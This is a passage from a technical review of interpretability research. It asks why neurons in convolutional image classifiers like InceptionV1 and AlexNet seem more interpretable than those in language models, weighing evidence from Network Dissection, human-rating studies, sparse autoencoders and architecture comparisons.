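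In the second process, a broad feature splits into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need three neurons instead of one, so the larger model would seem to represent the feature less cleanly. But matching neurons between two large models could find three clean neurons, where matching between two small ones would find only one. Some of the new matched neurons in larger models may therefore represent narrower versions of features that already had a neuron. The allocation model doesn't include splitting, because its features keep their identity and rank as the network grows.

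## Why convolutional vision networks seem to have more interpretable neurons than language models

Mechanistic interpretability began with networks that classify images, where many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. Such neurons appear to be rare in large language models, and Elhage and colleagues built their toy models partly to explain the difference. But the two kinds of network differ in their data, training task and architecture. Researchers have also mostly used different tests to judge the neurons in each, so some of the difference may come from the tests.

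Most of the early vision work was on convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image. At each position, every filter takes a weighted sum of nearby activations and usually passes it through a ReLU. A neuron here means one filter, which has an activation at every position.

### Clean and mixed neurons in InceptionV1

The best-known example is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues looked for meaningful algorithms in its weights by studying how its neurons connect. In 2020 they estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons well, and about 80 percent of those in the early layers.

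Curve detectors are probably the most thoroughly studied of these neurons. Each responds to curved edges in a particular orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) generated images that activated these neurons as strongly as possible. The images always contained curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. This is strong evidence that no unrelated image activates the neurons as much as a curve does, but it can't rule out weaker responses to unrelated images.

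Other clean neurons were more surprising. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that respond to boundaries with fine detail on one side and a smoother area on the other. Biologists had already found curve detectors in animals, but few people would have thought to look for this feature.

InceptionV1 also has polysemantic neurons, so many of its features share neurons. One neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and others respond to curves in two very different orientations. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers.

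### Matching neurons with labelled parts of images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested neurons in several convolutional networks against a fixed list of visual concepts. They combined existing collections of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and textures, and added colour labels automatically. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. They then compared the marked area with the area covered by each concept:

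IoU = area in both / area in either

A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

The threshold is lenient. If a concept covers as much of the images as the neuron's marked area does, an overlap of 8 percent is enough to pass, so 92 percent of the marked area can lie outside the concept. The threshold is still about 16 times the ratio expected by chance, so a neuron that passes is clearly related to the concept, but passing doesn't make it monosemantic.

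The most important experiment tested whether the neurons' axes were more interpretable than other directions. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise kinds of places, such as kitchens and coasts. They then applied a random rotation to the activations of its last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, and counted how many different concepts had detectors along the new axes. The number fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

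The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the rotated axes should have been about as interpretable as the original ones. An earlier study had claimed that random combinations of neurons were about as interpretable as single neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that rotation also made a second network much less interpretable.

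This is good evidence for the gate explanation's claim that features tend to line up with neurons. It does less to explain the contrast with language models, because neurons in Pythia 1B also detect two-word phrases better than random directions do.

### Scores that don't carry over to text

Vision and language neurons are hard to test in the same way. People can outline a lamp in a photograph, but a feature of text may depend on a whole paragraph or on the word that comes next. Some image scores also have no obvious equivalent for text. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, scores a neuron by how alike its most activating images are. People agreed with the ranking of two neurons 93.5 percent of the time when their scores were very different, but only 55.7 percent of the time when the scores were close.

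Comparing published percentages would be misleading because they come from different tests. In the AlexNet trained on places, people agreed with an earlier written description for 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, or 76 percent. In GPT-2 XL, only about 0.3 percent of neurons scored highly in Bills and colleagues' test. But people judged the AlexNet neurons only by the 15 images that activated them most, while Bills and colleagues tested how well a description predicted a neuron's activations. Most of the 194 AlexNet neurons might well fail that test.

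Earlier researchers had called a neuron an object detector if more than 75 percent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded AlexNet's responses to 721,536 images that it classified correctly, an average of about 720 per category. A neuron with 50 lamps among its top 60 images would count as an object detector, but those lamps would be only about 7 percent of a typical category. The most selective neurons they found missed many images of their object, responded to many images of other things, or both. The same was true of supposed object detectors in InceptionV1 and another convolutional network, VGG-16.

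A neuron that detects an object poorly may still respond to a single feature. For example, a neuron that responds only to lampshades will miss lamps without shades and respond to shades in other scenes. But the result makes it risky to infer from the images that activate neurons most strongly that convolutional networks have dedicated neurons for whole objects.

One way around the problem is to study images and text in the same network. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined the 50 inputs that most activated each neuron in a model that takes both. It found one neuron for lamps and another for aeroplanes and airports, both of which responded to pictures and words. Other neurons were mixed. One responded to donuts and carrots, and another responded to "There are" in some texts and "laptop" in others. These are selected examples, so they don't show whether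 image neurons are cleaner than text neurons. Counting the clean neurons for each kind of input would be more useful.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* applies the same rule to vision and language models, and finds that the number of matched neurons grows with model size at similar rates in both. However, all of its models are transformers, so the results don't show whether convolutional networks are different.

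### Common features and rare facts

The importance explanation accounts for the contrast most naturally. Edges, colours and curves appear in nearly every photograph, so an early vision layer may have fairly few common features to represent. A curve detector is active at roughly one position in ten. But language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, whom Elhage and colleagues expect to come up less than once in a million tokens.

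The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues shows how much this could matter. In that model, the least important feature with its own dimension is (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important feature with any capacity, where k is the features' kurtosis. If all features are active 10 percent of the time, k is 18 and the ratio is 8.5, so most features either get their own dimension or aren't represented. If they are active once in a million inputs, the ratio is about 900,000, so features across a huge range of importance share dimensions.

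Elhage and colleagues use the same argument to explain why InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in later layers. Features become sparser with depth, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge. They suggest that the reverse happens at the start of a language model, where the first MLP layer may need many rare features to make distinctions such as "die" in English from "die" in German or Dutch.

Human ratings don't show the same trend with depth. In AlexNet, people accepted the descriptions of 59 percent of neurons in the first layer, 49 percent in the second and 76 percent in the last. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Zimmermann and colleagues, also found no substantial link between depth and interpretability in seven of its nine networks. In the other two, later layers were more interpretable. People may find objects easier to describe than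 textures, which would hide an increase in mixing.

Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether neurons with sparser activations were easier to interpret and found no meaningful relationship. This doesn't refute the argument about rare features, because a neuron that responds to many rare features can be active often.

The long tail of rare facts that a language model learns may have as much to do with its training task as with language. The visual world also contains many rare things, but a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories can ignore most of them. A language model has to predict every token in its training text, including rare names. If this difference explains why vision networks seem to have more interpretable neurons, those trained on a more demanding task should have more neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

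Zimmermann and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on about a million ImageNet images, with a version trained on 400 million captioned images. Captions mention many more things than ImageNet's 1,000 labels do, yet the two networks differed little in interpretability. The long-tail argument predicts a larger difference, but only if the caption-trained network has learned many more features, and a network of the same size may not represent most of the extra things that captions mention.

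### Architecture: filters, residual streams and gates

Weight reuse can't easily explain why convolutional vision networks seem to have more interpretable neurons than language models, because both reuse weights. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, and a transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token position. This reuse might help explain why both have any interpretable neurons. A convolutional network doesn't need separate features for a curve at the top left and a curve at the bottom right, so it has fewer features to represent, and training uses each filter many times per image.

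A better candidate explanation is how activations reach the next layer after the gate. In a simple convolutional network, the next layer receives each neuron's activation directly, along the same axes on which the ReLU acted. In GPT2-medium, the activations of 4,096 neurons first pass through the output weights into a residual stream with 1,024 dimensions. The stream can carry at most 1,024 independent combinations of them, so some interference is likely even if each neuron represents only one feature. Dedicating neurons to single features may therefore help the next layer less than it does in a convolutional network.

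Residual connections alone don't seem to prevent interpretable neurons. Among the networks that Bau and colleagues tested, ResNet had the most concept detectors, followed by VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Like a transformer, ResNet adds each block's output to a running sum, but it applies a ReLU to that sum, which gives the sum natural axes that a transformer's residual stream lacks. The ranking is weak evidence, since the last layers of these networks have very different numbers of neurons.

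GPT2 also uses a different activation function, GELU, which has a less sharp threshold than ReLU. If a neuron has a bias of −0.3 and an unrelated feature adds 0.1 to its input, the output stays at zero with ReLU but changes by 0.03 with GELU, almost a third of the interference. If the neuron's weights and bias are ten times as large, only about 4 percent of the interference gets through GELU. A network can therefore make GELU behave much more like ReLU by learning larger weights, although weight decay discourages this. ReLU and GELU also gave the same overall pattern of sharing in experiments by Scherlis and colleagues.

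Vision transformers test the effect of architecture more directly, because they process images with much the same kind of MLP layer, GELU and residual stream as GPT-2. If these parts were the main reason for mixed neurons, vision transformers should have far fewer interpretable neurons than convolutional networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues studied several vision networks, including a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network that also uses GELU. For each neuron, participants saw images that activated it strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did somewhat worse on the vision transformer and ConvNeXt than on InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old, but the gap was smaller than the usual contrast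 between vision and language models would suggest.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of comparison. They repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which say little about what the neuron detects. Participants still scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Participants could apparently rule out one answer by working out what the neuron did not respond to.

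ResNet-50, the convolutional network, originally scored 83 percent, and the vision transformer scored 80 percent. ResNet-50 gained about 23 points over its new baseline and the transformer gained about 27, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal disappears if we divide each gain by the largest possible gain, because both networks then score about 57 percent. With either correction, the experiment gives no evidence that convolutional networks have more interpretable neurons than vision transformers.

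This is the best reason to look for the cause in the data, the task or the people judging the neurons, rather than mainly in the transformer architecture. However, the test was easy because it used the images that activated each neuron most strongly. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead used new images from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations, scores fell sharply for both networks they tested. Two architectures could therefore score similarly on the top images but very differently on images that activate the neurons less strongly.

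### What people can recognise

Most people can see at once that nine photographs all contain dog snouts. Nine passages of text take much longer to read, and what they share may be a point of grammar or the word likely to come next. Some of the apparent difference in interpretability could therefore exist even if neurons in vision and language models were equally specific to single features.

Differences between layers of a vision network support this. When Bau and colleagues asked a second group of people to check descriptions that the first group had accepted, agreement was 82 percent for AlexNet's first layer and 91 percent for its last. They suggest that people are better at recognising objects and parts than the shapes and textures in lower layers. Patterns in text, such as those in legal prose, may be even harder to agree on.

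Images can also make people too confident. In their main study, Colin and colleagues showed participants what activated a feature and asked them to describe it or click where it would appear in a new image. They used features from sparse autoencoders, not neurons. Of the six vision transformers, DINOv2 had the features that participants described most confidently, but participants also scored lowest at locating those features and agreed least in their descriptions.

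### Features that InceptionV1's neurons don't show

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to check how closely InceptionV1's neurons correspond to single features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the five early layers that researchers had studied most closely. If nearly every feature in those layers had a dedicated neuron, the autoencoders should mostly have found the same features that the neurons represent.

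Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched known curve detectors. Others detected curves at orientations that had no neuron of their own, which filled gaps in the family. Another feature responded to changes in brightness in one direction. Earlier researchers had been unable to classify the neuron most involved in this feature. The autoencoder divided that neuron among features for brightness changes in several directions, colour contrasts and more complex patterns.

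Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two orientations. Her autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When she trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the combined feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the combined feature was partly a failure of the autoencoder.

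These examples come from what Gorton calls a very early report, and they don't show how many neurons are mixed. Orientation is also continuous, so an autoencoder can divide it into more or fewer features depending on its settings. Still, the examples come from the part of InceptionV1 where clean neurons seemed most common. In experiments Gorton later added to the paper, many features were also spread across the parallel branches within InceptionV1's layers. Even the most concentrated features had only about 80 percent of their positive weight on one branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread across layers too.

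*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also found directions in convolutional networks that were more meaningful than single neurons, using an automatic score checked against human judgements. In a small pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a 28 percent success rate for explaining 100 random neurons, well below the rate for autoencoder features.

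### Changing one factor at a time

Bau and colleagues came closest to separating the causes within vision. They trained variants of AlexNet and counted the concepts that the last convolutional layer detected.

| Change to AlexNet | Effect on concept detectors |
|---|---|
| Different random initial weights | About the same number |
| Training on places instead of objects | More |
| No dropout in the final layers | More for textures, fewer for objects |
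| Batch normalisation in every convolutional layer | Far fewer |
| 768 neurons instead of 256, and no hidden layers after them | Many more |

The first result suggests that luck has little effect on how many interpretable neurons form, though it could still affect which concepts get them. Changing the training images supports the importance explanation, since the architecture stayed the same. A place usually contains several objects, so detecting objects is useful for recognising it.

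Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activations to a standard range during training. It slightly improved accuracy but made the neurons much less interpretable. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate features away from the neuron axes more easily. If so, a training method can reduce alignment with neurons without reducing what the network has learned. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training ResNet34 to keep its filters orthogonal had the opposite effect, producing more concept detectors at every layer.

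The wider layer's result fits the idea that features share neurons because neurons are scarce. But widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that recognising places may need only a limited number of concepts. The second possibility would help explain the contrast with language models, which could probably always benefit from learning another rare fact. However, the test covered only about 1,200 concepts, so it couldn't count neurons that detected anything else.

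In an older experiment that Gale and colleagues recount, Bowers and others trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to model human short-term memory. Some neurons became perfectly selective for one letter or word, far more selective than any neuron Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet. These neurons appeared only when the network had to recall a series of words, and so represent several at once, not when it learned words one at a time. So a network trained on words can have more selective neurons than one trained on images. The difference between the two versions also fits the toy-model result that features which appear together tend not to share neurons.

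The closest experiment in language models replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, which made more neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations. Like the vision experiments, it used only one kind of data, so it can't show how much of the contrast between vision and language models comes from the difference between images and text.

Separating the effects of data and architecture would require matched models. Researchers could train ReLU and GELU versions of the same small transformer on image patches and on text, and train a convolutional network on the same images. To test the effect of the residual stream, they could make it as wide as the MLP layer and apply a ReLU to it after every layer. They could also train image models to recognise 100, 1,000 or 10,000 categories from the same photographs, which would increase the number of useful features without changing the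 images.

All the neurons would then have to pass the same test. An automatic judge could describe each neuron from some of its activations, then use the description to predict the rest, both weak and strong. A control like the one Colin and colleagues used would give the score for uninformative examples. To test the judge itself on images and text, researchers could give it artificial neurons that each respond to exactly one known feature. If it described these neurons much better for images than for text, at least part of the apparent difference in interpretability would come from the judge.
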